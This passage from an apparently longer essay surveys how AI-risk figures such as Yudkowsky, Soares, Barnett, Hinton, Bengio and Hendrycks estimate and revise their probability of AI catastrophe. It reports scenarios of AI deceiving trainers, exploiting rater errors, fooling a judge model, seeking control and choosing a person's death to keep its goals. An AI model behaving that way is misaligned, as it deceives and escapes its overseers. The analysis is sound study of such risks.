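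In June 2022 Yudkowsky followed with *AGI Ruin*, 43 numbered points that he called a "poorly organized list of individual rants". He thought existing techniques could not meet even his low bar for success, "please don't disassemble literally everyone with probability roughly 1", which required neither perfect values nor a proof of safety.

Their pessimism predated both posts. According to MIRI's 2024 strategy update, Soares wrote in December 2020 that the research push MIRI had begun in 2017 had "largely failed". In his 2021 exchange with Carlsmith, he put the probability of catastrophe by 2070 at no less than 77% on a three-premise argument and 69% on the six-premise one.

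Yudkowsky's tone did not change after ChatGPT's release. In February 2023 he said on the podcast *Bankless* that ChatGPT alone could not end the world, but that some of the money pouring into AI would probably accomplish something. On 29 March, two weeks after GPT-4's release, he wrote in TIME that if anyone builds a superhumanly smart AI under anything like present circumstances, the most likely result is that "literally everyone on Earth will die". He called this "the obvious thing that would happen", not a remote chance. He had not signed the pause letter because he thought it asked for too little. He wanted an indefinite worldwide halt to large training runs, and thought nuclear powers should accept some risk of nuclear war to enforce it.

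The TIME sentence gives a conditional estimate with no deadline, so it depends little on timelines. Alexander's list, from the same month, puts Yudkowsky above 90%, and more recent lists put him above 95%. Both figures are consistent with a constant 99%, so they do not document a revision.

### Why an obedient chatbot did not reassure them

Yudkowsky thinks a weak AI will usually behave well whether or not a powerful one would be safe. In an example from his early writing, developers reward an AI for making people smile. While it is weak, it tells jokes. If it were powerful enough, it could cover the planet with tiny smiling faces, which would score better. The general point is that a pleasant-sounding goal can work under weak optimisation and fail under strong optimisation. More complicated goals can fail in the same way, but the failure is harder to foresee.

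An AI could also know exactly what its designers meant and have no reason to care. MIRI's 2017 research agenda used the example of contraception. Natural selection "intended" sex for reproduction, but people who learn this do not start to find contraceptives abhorrent. Soares had written something similar well before GPT-4, in the abstract of a paper on value learning, which said that a machine clever enough to understand its designers' intentions "would not necessarily act as intended".

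In the comments on Barnett's post, a defender of MIRI's position argued that reality "bites back" against false beliefs but not against wrong preferences. An AI that reasons badly about chemistry will probably reason badly about economics too, so training for competence tends to correct its beliefs generally. But an AI can be excellent at both subjects without caring about human welfare.

The commenter imagined developers who want an AI to maximise the amount of diamond in the universe. If the AI instead comes to want as many digits of pi as possible, but works out that its programmers will reward it for making diamonds, it will make diamonds during training, and the developers won't be able to tell it apart from the AI they wanted. An AI with half of the right values is under no pressure to acquire the other half. Developers also can't train an AI not to destroy the world by penalising it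 afterwards.

Human ratings are an unreliable target in any case. Yudkowsky points out in item 20 of his list, quoted in *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings*, that raters make regular, predictable errors. An AI that learned perfectly what earns a high rating would learn those errors too. He concludes that maximising the ratings perfectly "kills" the people who gave them.

Another commenter disputed the diamond argument, saying that developers write the training objective and so can make it penalize bad preferences as strongly as false beliefs. The commenter added that feedback becomes more detailed as an AI improves, so a model that has learned never to lie will be penalized for telling the truth to a Nazi looking for someone in hiding, and will learn the exception. Someone else asked how anybody could know that GPT-4 only predicts human preferences and does not share them, and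 what we would observe differently if it did. Nobody in the thread could settle that question, because nobody could read GPT-4's motives from its internals. Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope later argued more fully that training makes AI easy to control.

### Barnett's argument

Barnett, in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023), agrees with Yudkowsky and Soares that MIRI never expected advanced AI to be unable to understand human values, and that getting an AI to care about them was always part of the problem. His claim concerns a task between understanding and caring, which MIRI had called value identification. The task is to produce an explicit function that distinguishes good outcomes from bad ones. An AI that merely understands human values might lie about them or say nothing. People can use an explicit function to evaluate any outcome, and could in principle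 give it to another AI as its goal.

Barnett collects evidence that MIRI once expected this to be hard. In Yudkowsky's essay on the hidden complexity of wishes, someone asks a genie to get their mother out of a building, and the genie throws her out. In a 2017 talk, Soares compared AI to the broom in the film *Fantasia*, which floods the room after Mickey Mouse orders it to fill a cauldron. He called this "pretty realistic" as fictional depictions of AI go. In a 2016 paper, he wrote that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human would be "no easy task".

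GPT-4 usually does what people mean and gives reasonable answers to ethical questions. Barnett concludes that it is probably on the way to a solution that is "about as good as humans". He thinks people will soon be able to ask a model whether an outcome is good and use its answer as the human value function. He therefore thinks Yudkowsky, Soares and Bensinger should now consider alignment easier than they once did. He does not claim that GPT-4 cares about people or that the whole problem is solved.

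He guesses that the mistake may have come from MIRI expecting AI to master language only just before it reached AGI, too late for anyone to use that mastery. In 2010 a commenter wrote that controlling Earth's destiny was only modestly harder than understanding a sentence in English, and Yudkowsky praised the line. Bensinger has conceded that he and Yudkowsky did not expect language ability like GPT-3's or GPT-4's so early, and that its early arrival changed some of their models of AI. But other readers pointed out that the 2010 remark concerns how soon superintelligence follows language, and does not bear directly on how hard alignment is.

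### The replies

The people arguing under the post had three problems in mind, and they often answered a point about one with a point about another.

| Problem | Barnett's view of GPT-4 | Replies from MIRI |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding: the AI can predict what people would approve of | Solved, and MIRI never thought it the obstacle | A superintelligence was always going to manage this |
| Specification: people can query a function that judges outcomes about as well as a person | Close to solved, and MIRI had thought it hard | Never an important part of the problem |
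| Motivation: a powerful AI pursues those outcomes | Unsolved | Most of the problem, and GPT-4 hardly touches it |

Yudkowsky wrote that he had "never since 1996" thought it would be hard to get a superintelligence to predict what a human would approve of. He had stressed the complexity of wishes because, he said, nobody has a reliable way of getting any particular goal into an AI's preferences, and a complicated goal makes the attempt harder and more dangerous. He compared progress in prediction to better ball bearings for a perpetual motion machine. The machine might need good bearings, but making them brings nobody closer to building it.

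Soares also thought that Barnett had misunderstood him, and found it hard to see why GPT-4's ethical answers should matter. As best he could tell, Barnett's argument was roughly that GPT-4 answers ethical questions as a by-product of ordinary training, so human values are easier to extract from data than Soares had thought, and alignment is easier to that extent. But Soares put the task of picking something worth optimising for at under 20% of the problem, so even a complete solution would leave most of his pessimism intact. Elsewhere he has made a smaller concession. An AI that developed with little exposure to humanity might find people completely foreign, and he agreed that this possible reason to expect trouble does not apply to language models.

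Barnett protested that all three had answered a claim he did not make. After he restated the distinction, Bensinger said he now saw why Barnett treated a queryable function as more than good language ability, but he did not think MIRI had ever considered it an important part of alignment. Bensinger had helped write the documents that used the cauldron example, and he said they illustrated a gap in theory: it is strangely difficult to write down a formal goal that fills one cauldron without serious side effects. Another commenter remembered MIRI saying repeatedly that nobody knew how to get a general-purpose AI to do simple everyday tasks safely, and thought GPT-4 had shown otherwise. Bensinger admitted that in retrospect MIRI should have been more explicit about the problem of motivation.

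Barnett has the stronger case about what was emphasized historically. In the 2017 talk, Soares drew one arrow for specifying an AI's objective and another for getting the AI to pursue it, and presented both as critical work. But one of Barnett's strongest quotations, from a page on MIRI's old reference site Arbital that he assumes Yudkowsky wrote, also counts against him. The page describes a function that takes a complete physical description of the universe and returns its true value "in all its glory". According to the page, having this function would probably solve the whole problem for a superintelligence. GPT-4 does much less than this function, giving text answers that resemble an average person's. Barnett replies that Yudkowsky has said elsewhere that survival does not require perfect values.

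### Does a queryable judge help?

For today's probabilities, the relevant question is whether such a function makes a good outcome more likely, not what MIRI once believed. A reader who tried to reconcile the two sides suggested why it might. If values are complicated, an AI is unlikely to end up with them by chance, but developers can now point to them with a very short instruction to call GPT and ask what is good.

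One reply from the pessimists was that an instruction to dial a random phone number and ask whoever answers is just as short, and nobody thinks it solves alignment. A defender of Barnett objected that a person on the phone would be too slow and know too little about each decision, while a model could grade every step an AI takes. Both objections are about engineering rather than motivation.

A more technical comment does address it. The better an AI understands the world, the less information it takes to point to human values within that understanding, but the same is true of every other goal. Training tends to produce the simplest goal that fits the data, so the result depends on whether human values are simple compared with the alternatives, which GPT-4's grasp of ethics doesn't show.

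Daniel Kokotajlo, then at OpenAI, pressed Barnett to describe the plan concretely. Developers would ask a future model whether outcomes are good, use its answers as the reward for training a more capable agent, and assume some solution to the problem of motivation. Barnett agreed that this was basically his proposal, and gave the general strategy a better than 50% chance of working to his own satisfaction. Kokotajlo thought the assumed step sounded like "basically the whole alignment problem". He imagined an agent whose goal is to produce whatever the judge would rate highly. Long after training, it reads a paper containing a string of harmful text that happens to fool the judge, and it produces that text.

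A year later, Barnett still stood by the argument but thought the post's careless wording had made the misreading easy.

### Barnett's own estimate

In June 2023 Barnett had answered Greg Colbourn's question *If your AGI x-risk estimates are low* (2023), which asked people with low estimates why they expected things to turn out well. Barnett put his probability of doom in the single digits if doom means that AIs suddenly take over the world without our consent and then quickly kill everyone. He said his probability of human extinction or disempowerment from any cause was higher, especially over very long periods, but did not give a figure.

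The wider definition matters a great deal because the future Barnett considered most likely ends with AIs in control. In that future, capabilities grow without sudden jumps, governments regulate before AI is dangerous enough to take over, and companies spend billions on safety. Competition then pushes people to hand over nearly every job, including management. Wages fall close to zero, and a large welfare state supports everyone. In May 2023 he had described a worse version, in which the AIs' values drift over the years until they stop listening to humans, without any deception at the start. He called that "somewhat likely" but put it below 50%, mainly because people could use AI to foresee the problem and ask how to prevent it.

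Barnett and Yudkowsky disagree sharply about whether an AI will suddenly kill everyone. Barnett is far less optimistic about humans keeping control of the future than "single digits" suggests. Colbourn thought that even his good scenario could lose nearly all of the future's value through subtle misalignment.

### What would lower the number

A forecaster at 95% can be right not to move, but only if the evidence was about as likely whichever way things turn out. Bayes' rule gives the size of the change:

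new odds of doom = old odds × P(evidence, if doom) / P(evidence, if survival)

A 95% probability of catastrophe means odds of 19 to 1. If chatbots like GPT-4 were twice as likely to appear in a world that survives as in one that doesn't, the odds would fall to 9.5 to 1, or about 90%.

| Starting probability | Evidence 2 times likelier if we survive | 5 times likelier | 20 times likelier |
|---|---|---|---|
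| 50% | 33% | 17% | 5% |
| 90% | 82% | 64% | 31% |
| 95% | 90% | 79% | 49% |
| 99% | 98% | 95% | 83% |

Someone at 99% can therefore accept a fair amount of good news and still publish "above 90%". Evidence five times as likely if humanity survives as if it doesn't would lower their estimate to about 95%, and the published figure would not show the change.

Yudkowsky says that MIRI did not expect GPT-4, because the path to superintelligence is harder to predict than the end point. He can consistently keep his estimate despite the surprise, since a surprise should change the odds between two views only if one made it more likely than the other. But his case would be stronger if he had written the forecast down in advance. Zvi Mowshowitz thought that Barnett had misread the situation, but granted that the evidence had to count for something. People would have been more worried if GPT-4 had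 lacked common sense, so by conservation of expected evidence they should be at least slightly less worried given that it has common sense.

Yudkowsky also described two updates of his own in the thread. He called the arrival of AI through deep learning "a huge update against alignment success", because nobody can see what such systems are doing inside. He counted it as a small update in favour if language models end up at the centre of advanced AI, since developers might manage to make readable sentences an essential part of how the AI thinks. Together, the two would leave him more worried than before. He gave no figures or dates for either update.

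They offered less on what would give them more hope. Barnett asked Soares to name something that people can do but language models won't be able to do by, say, 2028. Soares proposed training a model only on data up to 1990, asking it what superintelligent machines should do, and seeing whether it came up with the indirect proposals that alignment researchers later devised, such as having the AI work out what humanity would want if it were wiser. He did not expect the next models to manage this, and thought success would be at least some evidence. But he called it only tangentially a test of the relevant ability, and it measures insight, which by his own argument is little evidence of motive.

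Bensinger asked how, concretely, good language ability would put people in a better position to handle superintelligence, or what further ability it would unlock in time. One commenter suggested making AI systems reason in text that people can read. Bensinger agreed that this was worth studying, and MIRI had already started a similar project, but he doubted that it solved a major part of the problem. He said he would be satisfied by an AI that built the technology for scanning and emulating human brains and then shut itself down. But that would already be a success, so it can't serve as an early sign of one.

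Sympathetic readers were more specific about what would change their minds. Vojtěch Kovařík, who shared MIRI's reading of the old arguments, would shift his view if nobody could trick language models into misbehaving, provided this was not just the result of filters the developers had put around them. Another reader started from Yudkowsky's old claim that evolution wrote human values into the genome. GPT-4 is about a thousand times larger than the genome, so on that theory it has ample room to represent those values. This reader would be surprised if a model much smaller than the genome represented them accurately.

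None of the three MIRI writers gave a number for any of these, such as the probability they would hold if a model passed Soares's test. Their theory also implies that the decisive evidence would come when AI reaches or exceeds human ability, when a failure might leave no one to record it. They could be right about this, but it makes near-certainty hard to check. Someone who is nearly certain should therefore give readers more intermediate predictions than someone at 20%.

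### From alignment to politics, 2024–2026

Their overall estimate held steady, but their views on its parts shifted. MIRI's 2024 strategy update made public communication and policy the institute's top priority, according to its April newsletter (MIRI, 2024). MIRI had grown more pessimistic that people would solve alignment in time, and relatively more hopeful that governments might agree to halt frontier AI development for a very long time. Yudkowsky has also remarked that the public reacted to AI more sensibly than he had expected. In the three-factor split, the misalignment factor rose and the containment factor fell, but MIRI published no total that would show which change was larger.

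Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025. Its central claim is that if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like current techniques and current understanding, "everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die". The title omits the qualification about techniques and understanding, and the book calls for an international halt to keep the condition from being met. The claim matches the TIME article's in wording and confidence, although two and a half years and several generations of chatbots separate them. While raising funds that year, MIRI (2025) described the book and its publicity as unlike anything it had tried before.

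The book led to a public dispute between Bensinger and William MacAskill, whose 3% estimate appears near the top of Alexander's list. Replying under *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, MacAskill said that Bensinger had misunderstood his views. He also called the present situation crazy and said the option of slowing AI down would be extremely valuable, so the two camps had come closer on policy than on probability.

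In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be*, Carlsmith argues that developers need an AI that follows instructions and reliably refuses options for going rogue, not one whose long-term goals would be safe to maximise. He argues that this leaves much more room for error. If he is right, an AI with strange values could still be safe, and the claim that imperfect training would lead to everyone's death would need a separate argument. Yudkowsky's published figure remains above 95%.

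## Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Dan Hendrycks: three rises with different reasons

Yudkowsky was so pessimistic before ChatGPT that he could hardly become more so in 2023. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, started out less pessimistic, and all three have said that they became more worried. Hinton talked mostly about how soon AI would surpass people, Bengio about that and the misuse of AI, and Hendrycks about competition.

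None of the three seems to have published a probability before ChatGPT. AI Impacts' *Quantitative Estimates of AI Risk*, a table of published estimates last updated in December 2023, has two entries for Carlsmith and none for them, although its compilers call it very incomplete. So there is no documented revision in the strict sense. Hinton and Bengio said their estimates had risen, and Hendrycks also gave the number he remembered starting from.

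### What changed for Hinton in spring 2023

By 2015, Hinton already doubted that people could control an AI smarter than themselves. In *The Doomsday Invention*, a New Yorker profile of Nick Bostrom, Khatchadourian (2015) reported that Bostrom asked Hinton why he was doing the research, and Hinton answered that "the prospect of discovery is too sweet". Khatchadourian then asked whether an AI could be controlled. Hinton said this was like asking whether a child can control its parents. He said a baby can control its mother because of biological hardwiring, but otherwise less intelligent things have a poor record of controlling more intelligent ones.

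In May 2023 Hinton used the same argument. In an interview quoted by The Decoder (2023), he said he wasn't optimistic because he knew of no examples of less intelligent things controlling more intelligent ones. But he now expected AI smarter than people to arrive sooner. He had thought it was "30 to 50 years or even longer away", and Analytics India Magazine gives his new estimate as 5 to 20 years.

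Hinton gave a new date because he had changed his mind about how the brain compares with digital intelligence. He had always believed that the brain was better than the machines he was building, and that the machines would improve as they became more like it. Time (2023) dates his "slow eureka moment" to February 2023, between the releases of ChatGPT and GPT-4, when he realised that digital intelligence might already be better than the brain and just hadn't been scaled up as far.

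Hinton's main argument is that copies of a neural network can share what they learn faster than people can. A network stores what it has learned in the strengths of its connections. Two copies have the same connections, so each can study different material and then combine the changes, giving both copies what either learned. People can't do this because no two brains are wired alike, so they have to teach each other slowly in words. In an interview that Fortune (2023) reports, Hinton compared the copies to 10,000 people who all automatically know whatever one of them learns. At a conference the same week, he said that teaching someone quantum mechanics is "a long, painful process", according to Brown, in *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI*. He also said that language models hold perhaps a thousand times as much knowledge as a person, although they have far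 fewer connections than a brain. The University of Toronto's report on a later talk also attributes his alarm to the advantages of copying and sharing, along with fast progress in models such as ChatGPT and Google's PaLM.

This argument is about how capable AI will be, and it leaves open how hard AI is to align. In the three-factor split, it raises the probability of arrival and probably also of containment failure, since an AI that learns from thousands of copies at once would be harder to outwit. Shorter timelines can greatly raise an estimate that has a deadline. If in 2022 Hinton had seen a 20% chance of smarter-than-human AI within 30 years and a 20% chance of extinction if it came, his total would have been 4%. Raising only the chance of arrival to 90% would have made it 18%. These inputs are invented, but they show that shorter timelines alone could have taken him to roughly the number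 he later gave.

Hinton gave other reasons for worry in the same weeks. He expected developers to let AI systems set their own subgoals, and thought the systems would quickly find that "getting more control is a very good subgoal". That November, *Why the Godfather of A.I. Fears What He's Built* (Rothman, 2023) quoted him saying that nobody knows how to stop AI from ever wanting control. He had also come to think that Google could no longer be careful, because Microsoft had started a race that perhaps only global regulation could stop. This was a change in his view of institutions, but he stressed it much less than the date. His one source of hope was that an AI takeover threatens everyone, which gives them a reason to cooperate.

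There are two reasons to be careful with Hinton's story. His departure from Google is weaker evidence of how far his views moved than the headlines suggested. In Digital Watch's *Keynote interview with Geoffrey Hinton (remote) and Nicholas Thompson (in-person)*, he said he left for several reasons, including that he was 75 and had decided to retire then. His forecasts have also been wrong in both directions. Readers of *Geoff Hinton quits Google* (2023), a LessWrong discussion, recalled him saying in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. One reader judged that he had been mostly right about the technology but completely wrong about the profession, which still needed new doctors.

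The same discussion quotes the closest Hinton came to giving a number in those first interviews. He said that if people are asked how likely it is that someone in their family will fall seriously ill or be hit by a car, an optimist might say 5% and a pessimist might say it is certain, but a mildly depressed person will say about 40% and usually be right. He described himself as mildly depressed. The 40% refers to the chance of a family illness or accident, not of an AI catastrophe.

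### Above 50% and 10–20% are one position

On 27 June 2024 Hinton answered questions at METR, an organisation that tests what AI models can do. "I actually think the risk is more than 50 percent", he said of the existential threat. He added that he doesn't say so publicly because other people think the risk is smaller, and that a plausible figure accounting for the views of everyone he knows would be 10 to 20%.

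Hinton's first number is his independent impression, and the second is his all-things-considered estimate. He held both at once about the same event, which would be a contradiction only if he claimed both as his final answer. The numbers differ because he allows for being wrong when people he respects, such as Yann LeCun, who once worked under him, see almost no danger in the same machines.

He did not explain how he got from one number to the other. The simplest method is a weighted average. Suppose his own view is 55%, the average view of the people he has in mind is 5%, and he gives his own view one-fifth of the weight:

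0.2 × 55% + 0.8 × 5% = 15%

That is the middle of his public range. The next table keeps the weights and changes the beliefs.

| Case | Hinton's own view | Other people's average | Public figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 55% | 5% | 15% |
| His own view becomes much darker | 80% | 5% | 20% |
| His own view becomes much brighter | 30% | 5% | 10% |
| Only other people become more worried | 55% | 10% | 19% |

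On these assumptions, Hinton's own view could be anywhere between 30% and 80% without taking the public figure outside 10–20%. Averaging log odds instead of probabilities gives a similar result. His own view would need about 38% of the weight to reach 15%, and the same swings in it would then produce public figures of about 11% and 22%. So when Hinton repeats "10 to 20%" year after year, readers learn little about whether he finds the arguments stronger or weaker than before. In the last row, the public figure rises by four points only because his friends are more worried.

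One argument for Hinton discounting his own view so heavily is that equally expert people disagree with him, and he has no obvious reason to think that he is the one who reasoned correctly. But agreement among experts is weaker evidence when many of them haven't spent long on the question, and Hinton had recently decided that he had been wrong for decades about something most of his colleagues also believed. His estimate of more than 50% is the one to compare with Carlsmith's estimate from the six premises, since it reflects what he makes of the arguments, while 10–20% is a better guide to what he would bet on.

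People who quote Hinton often use only one of his two estimates. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a page on If Anyone Builds It, the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book, quotes his sentence about more than 50%, correctly labelled as his personal estimate, but leaves out the rest of his answer. PauseAI's *List of p(doom) values* notes that Hinton said "Kinda 50-50" about good outcomes for humanity and had earlier mentioned 10%, which looks like a fivefold rise. JLW Newsletter (2026) wrongly presents the 50% and the 10–20% as a fall over time. A chart built from such lists would show Hinton's estimate rising sharply and then falling, when he had answered two different questions.

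### Hinton's figure from December 2024 to 2026

In December 2024, Hinton said on BBC radio that there was a 10–20% chance of AI causing human extinction within 30 years. When the interviewer asked whether he had changed his mind about an earlier one-in-ten figure, he said "not really". Some newspapers nevertheless reported that his estimate had risen. The new range starts at the old figure, so it could be a small rise or no change, but his answer suggests no change.

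He has kept to the range since, but not to the question.

| When | Outcome | Deadline | Figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | the existential threat | none given | above 50% (own view); 10–20% (allowing for others) |
| December 2024 | human extinction | 30 years | 10–20% |
| Spring 2025 | AI takes control from humans | "eventually" | 10–20% |
| Mid-2025 or later | catastrophe | 20 years | 20% |
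| Mid-2026 | human extinction | 30 years | 10–20% |

The 2025 takeover figure comes from a television interview that TechSpot reported, and the 20-year figure comes from a summit session transcribed in Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?*. The mid-2026 figure comes from Puresource News (2026), a news aggregator and a weak source, but in September 2026 Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) was also still reporting 10–20% for human extinction.

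Hinton's 10–20% is probably his standing answer to any question about AI ending badly, rather than a separate estimate for each outcome. An AI takeover at any time should be more likely than human extinction within 30 years, since AI could take control later or without killing everyone. Giving both the same range makes sense only if a takeover would nearly always come soon and end in extinction. Hinton may believe something close to that. In 2023 he said that the machines might keep people around for a while to run the power stations, "but after that, maybe not".

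Hinton's timelines changed, but his public risk range stayed the same. In the Romanes Lecture at Oxford in February 2024, he put the probability that AI would be smarter than people within 20 years at 0.5. Analytics India Magazine presented this as a response to faster progress, but if his earlier range of 5 to 20 years meant that he expected such AI within 20 years, the 2024 forecast was longer. By spring 2025, according to Fortune, he thought AGI might arrive in 10 years or less and said that AI had developed faster than he expected. Shorter timelines explain why he became alarmed in 2023, but they seem to have had little influence on his risk estimate afterwards, possibly because he gives heavy weight to other people's views.

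Hinton puts little faith in the number. In a June 2025 interview transcribed by The Singju Post, he said that nobody knows how to estimate the probabilities. He said that LeCun's expectation that people will always stay in control and Yudkowsky's certainty that AI will wipe everyone out are both extreme. In the Nobel Prize interview *Geoffrey Hinton*, he said everyone knows that the remedy for climate change is to stop burning carbon, and only the political will is missing, but he sees no such remedy for AI. He thinks people have the next few years to find out whether the threat can be dealt with.

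In 2025 Hinton proposed that developers build AI that cares for people as a mother cares for her baby, as Shein (2025) reported that August in *Godfather of AI Proposes Maternal Programming Amid Dire Warnings for Humanity*. He chose this model because a baby controlling its mother is the only example he knows of something less intelligent controlling something more intelligent. According to TMTPost's *Hinton Tells Me That Maternal Instincts Are Key to Preventing AI Takeover*, he called the idea relatively new to him and said he had held it for only a few months. But he had already mentioned the baby and mother as the exception in his 2015 answer to Khatchadourian. His published range doesn't reflect any added hope from the proposal.

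### Bengio: half timelines, and an unknown share of misuse

By his own account, Bengio's change of mind began with his work. In his 2023 essay *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, he explains a remark he made to the BBC about how emotionally hard the situation is for people inside the field. He was asking himself whether racing to close the gap between current AI and human-level intelligence was aligned with his values or a danger to humanity. He asks researchers to admit that they may be wrong and have biases like everyone else, and to accept that important decisions have to be made anyway.

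Bengio says in *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) that he had already been interested in the subject for about a decade. He had spoken publicly about harms such as discrimination and the concentration of expertise, money and power in a few hands. He wrote the FAQ partly for himself, because he would have liked someone to convince him that there was no need to worry. In a July 2023 interview, he said that he had been asking people for such arguments for weeks and that none had persuaded him.

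In that interview he estimated "around, like, 20 percent probability that it turns out catastrophic". He based this on several inputs, two of which are public. One is a 50% chance that AI reaches human-level capabilities within a decade. The other is a better than even chance that AI or humans would then turn the technology against humanity at scale. At least one online list gives Bengio's estimate as 50%, apparently mistaking the first input for his overall probability of catastrophe.

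The two inputs multiply to more than 25%, so something else must bring the total down to 20%. The obvious candidate is the chance that people defend themselves and the attack fails. Whatever it is, the rest of the calculation has to come to 0.8 or less:

0.5 (human-level AI within a decade) × more than 0.5 (turned against humanity) × at most 0.8 (everything else) = about 20%

This calculation depends heavily on timelines. If Bengio became certain that human-level AI would arrive within the decade and changed nothing else, his total would double to 40%. If he had given such an early arrival only a 10% chance before ChatGPT, the same reasoning would have produced 4%. He did not publish an earlier figure, so it is unknown how much of his rise came from shorter timelines, but they alone could have taken him from a few per cent to 20% without any change in his view of alignment.

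The second input has no counterpart in Carlsmith's or Lifland's estimates. It covers both an AI that pursues its own goals and a terrorist, company or government that uses an obedient AI to attack people. Technical success at alignment would reduce the danger from an AI with its own goals but not the danger from misuse, which it might worsen by giving attackers a more reliable weapon. Bengio did not publish how he divided the input. If he split it evenly, and people resisted both kinds of attack equally well, about 10 of his 20 percentage points would concern AI takeover. That is close to Carlsmith's "above 10%", although Bengio's headline number appears twice as large.

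The deadline is also ambiguous. The 50% refers to a decade, so the total seems to cover only catastrophes from AI that arrives by about 2033. His figure for the whole century would be higher. Bengio didn't say whether he had averaged in the views of less worried colleagues, as Hinton does. He had listened to their arguments and found them unconvincing, which suggests, but doesn't prove, that the estimate reflects only his own view.

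Bengio has published no clear replacement for his 20% figure, but his reasons have changed. In October 2025 he told the Wall Street Journal that building machines far smarter than people, with preservation goals of their own, would be like creating a competitor to humanity. Fortune reports that he cited recent experiments in which an AI, forced to choose between keeping the goals it was given and causing a person's death, might choose the death. The situations were contrived, so the experiments are evidence that current training doesn't rule out such behaviour, but not much evidence of how often it would occur in use. This is an argument about alignment, supported by evidence that did not exist when he gave his figure in 2023.

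The Next Web's *The most-cited computer scientist alive says AI could make humanity extinct* reports Bengio's warning that extinction could come within a decade, and attributes the danger to the pace of development and the lack of independent oversight. Bengio had founded LawZero, a non-profit that works on AI designed to be safe from the start, in June 2025. In his 2023 estimate he already assumed an even chance of human-level AI by 2033, so his mention of a decade does not in itself mean that his timeline has shortened.

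### Hendrycks: from about 20% to above 80%

Hendrycks reported the largest rise of the three. In 2023 he wrote that his p(doom) was above 80% "but it has been lower in the past. Two years ago it was ~20%." The 20% estimate therefore dates from about 2021, roughly when Carlsmith was publishing his 5%. Hendrycks did not define doom or give a deadline in those sentences, and he gave no reason for the change.

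Lists usually date Hendrycks's figure to December 2023, because Fast Company's *P(doom) is AI's latest apocalypse metric. Here's how to calculate your score* (2023) came out on the 7th of that month. But he had held the view since at least April, when the economist Tyler Cowen argued with an estimate "above 80%" in Marginal Revolution's *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?* (2023). The extinction statement, which Hendrycks's own organisation published in May, and the Bletchley summit came too late to affect it. ChatGPT and GPT-4 came early enough to have affected it, but so did other events after 2021, so timing alone doesn't show what raised his estimate.

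Hendrycks's move from 20% to 80% took his odds of catastrophe from 1:4 to 4:1. To justify that, the evidence would have to be 16 times as likely in a world heading for catastrophe as in one that survives. Carlsmith's move from 5% to 10% needed a factor of about two. By the limit Carlsmith discusses, someone at 20% should see at most a 25% chance of ever reaching 80%, and the chance is that high only if their estimate falls to zero in every other case. If the other cases would have left Hendrycks at 10%, his chance of reaching 80% was one in seven. He hasn't said whether he met evidence he had thought unlikely or, like Carlsmith, had started too low.

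The best evidence of Hendrycks's reasons is what he published at the time. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, published two weeks after GPT-4's release, Hendrycks (2023) gave reasons for pessimism that hardly depend on any particular technical difficulty. He argues that natural selection acts on anything that varies, passes on its traits and spreads at different rates depending on those traits. AI systems will meet these conditions because there will be many of them, developers will build new ones from successful old ones, and companies and armies will adopt whichever work best for them. He expects competition to favour AI agents that replace people in their jobs, deceive others and gain power, since selfishness usually beats altruism between species. If these agents are also smarter than people, humanity could lose control of its future without anyone having chosen that.

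In an interview for Analytics India Magazine's *The Darwinian Tale of AI Ruling The World*, Hendrycks traced the idea partly to two books, *Darwin's Dangerous Idea* and *Moral Origins*, a work of anthropology. This suggests that he was moved more by finding a convincing argument than by alarm at a chatbot, though the timing of the paper allows for both.

Hendrycks argues that a company might know how to build a safe AI and still lose customers to a rival that skips the precautions. Yudkowsky thinks a reliable way to give an AI the right goals would remove most of the danger, but Hendrycks thinks it would remove less, because somebody would still profit from giving an AI ruthless goals. He would be more reassured by an end to racing between companies and between armies. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #9* criticizes this kind of competitive pressure. Microsoft's chief executive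 celebrated the idea of a race while the company's Bing chatbot was threatening users, and OpenAI gave ChatGPT the ability to send emails and make purchases days after its head of alignment warned against "scrambling to integrate" language models everywhere.

Hendrycks's public case rests mainly on competition, with weak alignment methods making the problem worse. The paper's remedies include carefully designing agents' motivations, limiting what agents can do and creating institutions that reward cooperation. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #2*, which introduced the paper to readers, also describes research in which language models playing text-based games often showed deceptive and power-seeking behavior. It says that research on reducing this behavior was at an early stage.

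Hendrycks's rise from 20% to above 80% suggests that he changed his mind about more than timelines. A product of probabilities can't be larger than its smallest factor, so if his later figure covers the same three steps as the split used here, he must have put each of them above 80%: that powerful AI arrives, that it is misaligned, and that institutions fail to contain it. Shorter timelines alone could explain the rise only if, in 2021, he gave arrival a chance below 25% and was already more than 80% sure that the rest would go wrong. That is possible if his estimate had a near deadline, but hard to believe if it had none, since few people who worry about AI think it so unlikely ever to arrive.

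Cowen was not persuaded that the paper justified the number. He argued that people choose which AI systems to copy and recommend, and that they prefer the ones that please them, as they preferred GPT-4 to GPT-3.5. Selection should therefore favour AI that is good to its users, at least for a while. He added that people can offer an AI incentives, as an employer does with staff. If AI systems are indifferent to risk, such contracts might work perfectly; if they dislike risk, they will shirk somewhat but still do a fair amount of work. Cowen wanted a formal model that included both points, like those that evolutionary biologists and economists use, and thought that anyone who publicly announces an 80% chance of catastrophe ought to have one.

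Selection for pleasing customers is weaker protection than Cowen suggests, since an AI may please the firm that owns it at everyone else's expense, and a deceptive one may please people until it no longer needs to. But he is right that Hendrycks's argument doesn't establish his probability. If sound, it shows which way competition pushes, but not how strongly compared with regulation, liability or customers' distaste for ruthless software. Depending on that relative strength, the estimate could be 20% or 80%.

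Hendrycks has not published a newer figure, so it is unclear whether his estimate has changed since. A magazine article reposted under the title *The AI Doomers Are Getting Doomier* (2025) describes him and Soares as leading figures in a group that was becoming more fatalistic in 2025. His estimate of "above 80%" would still be accurate if he has become more pessimistic.

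## Paul Christiano: several numbers for several questions

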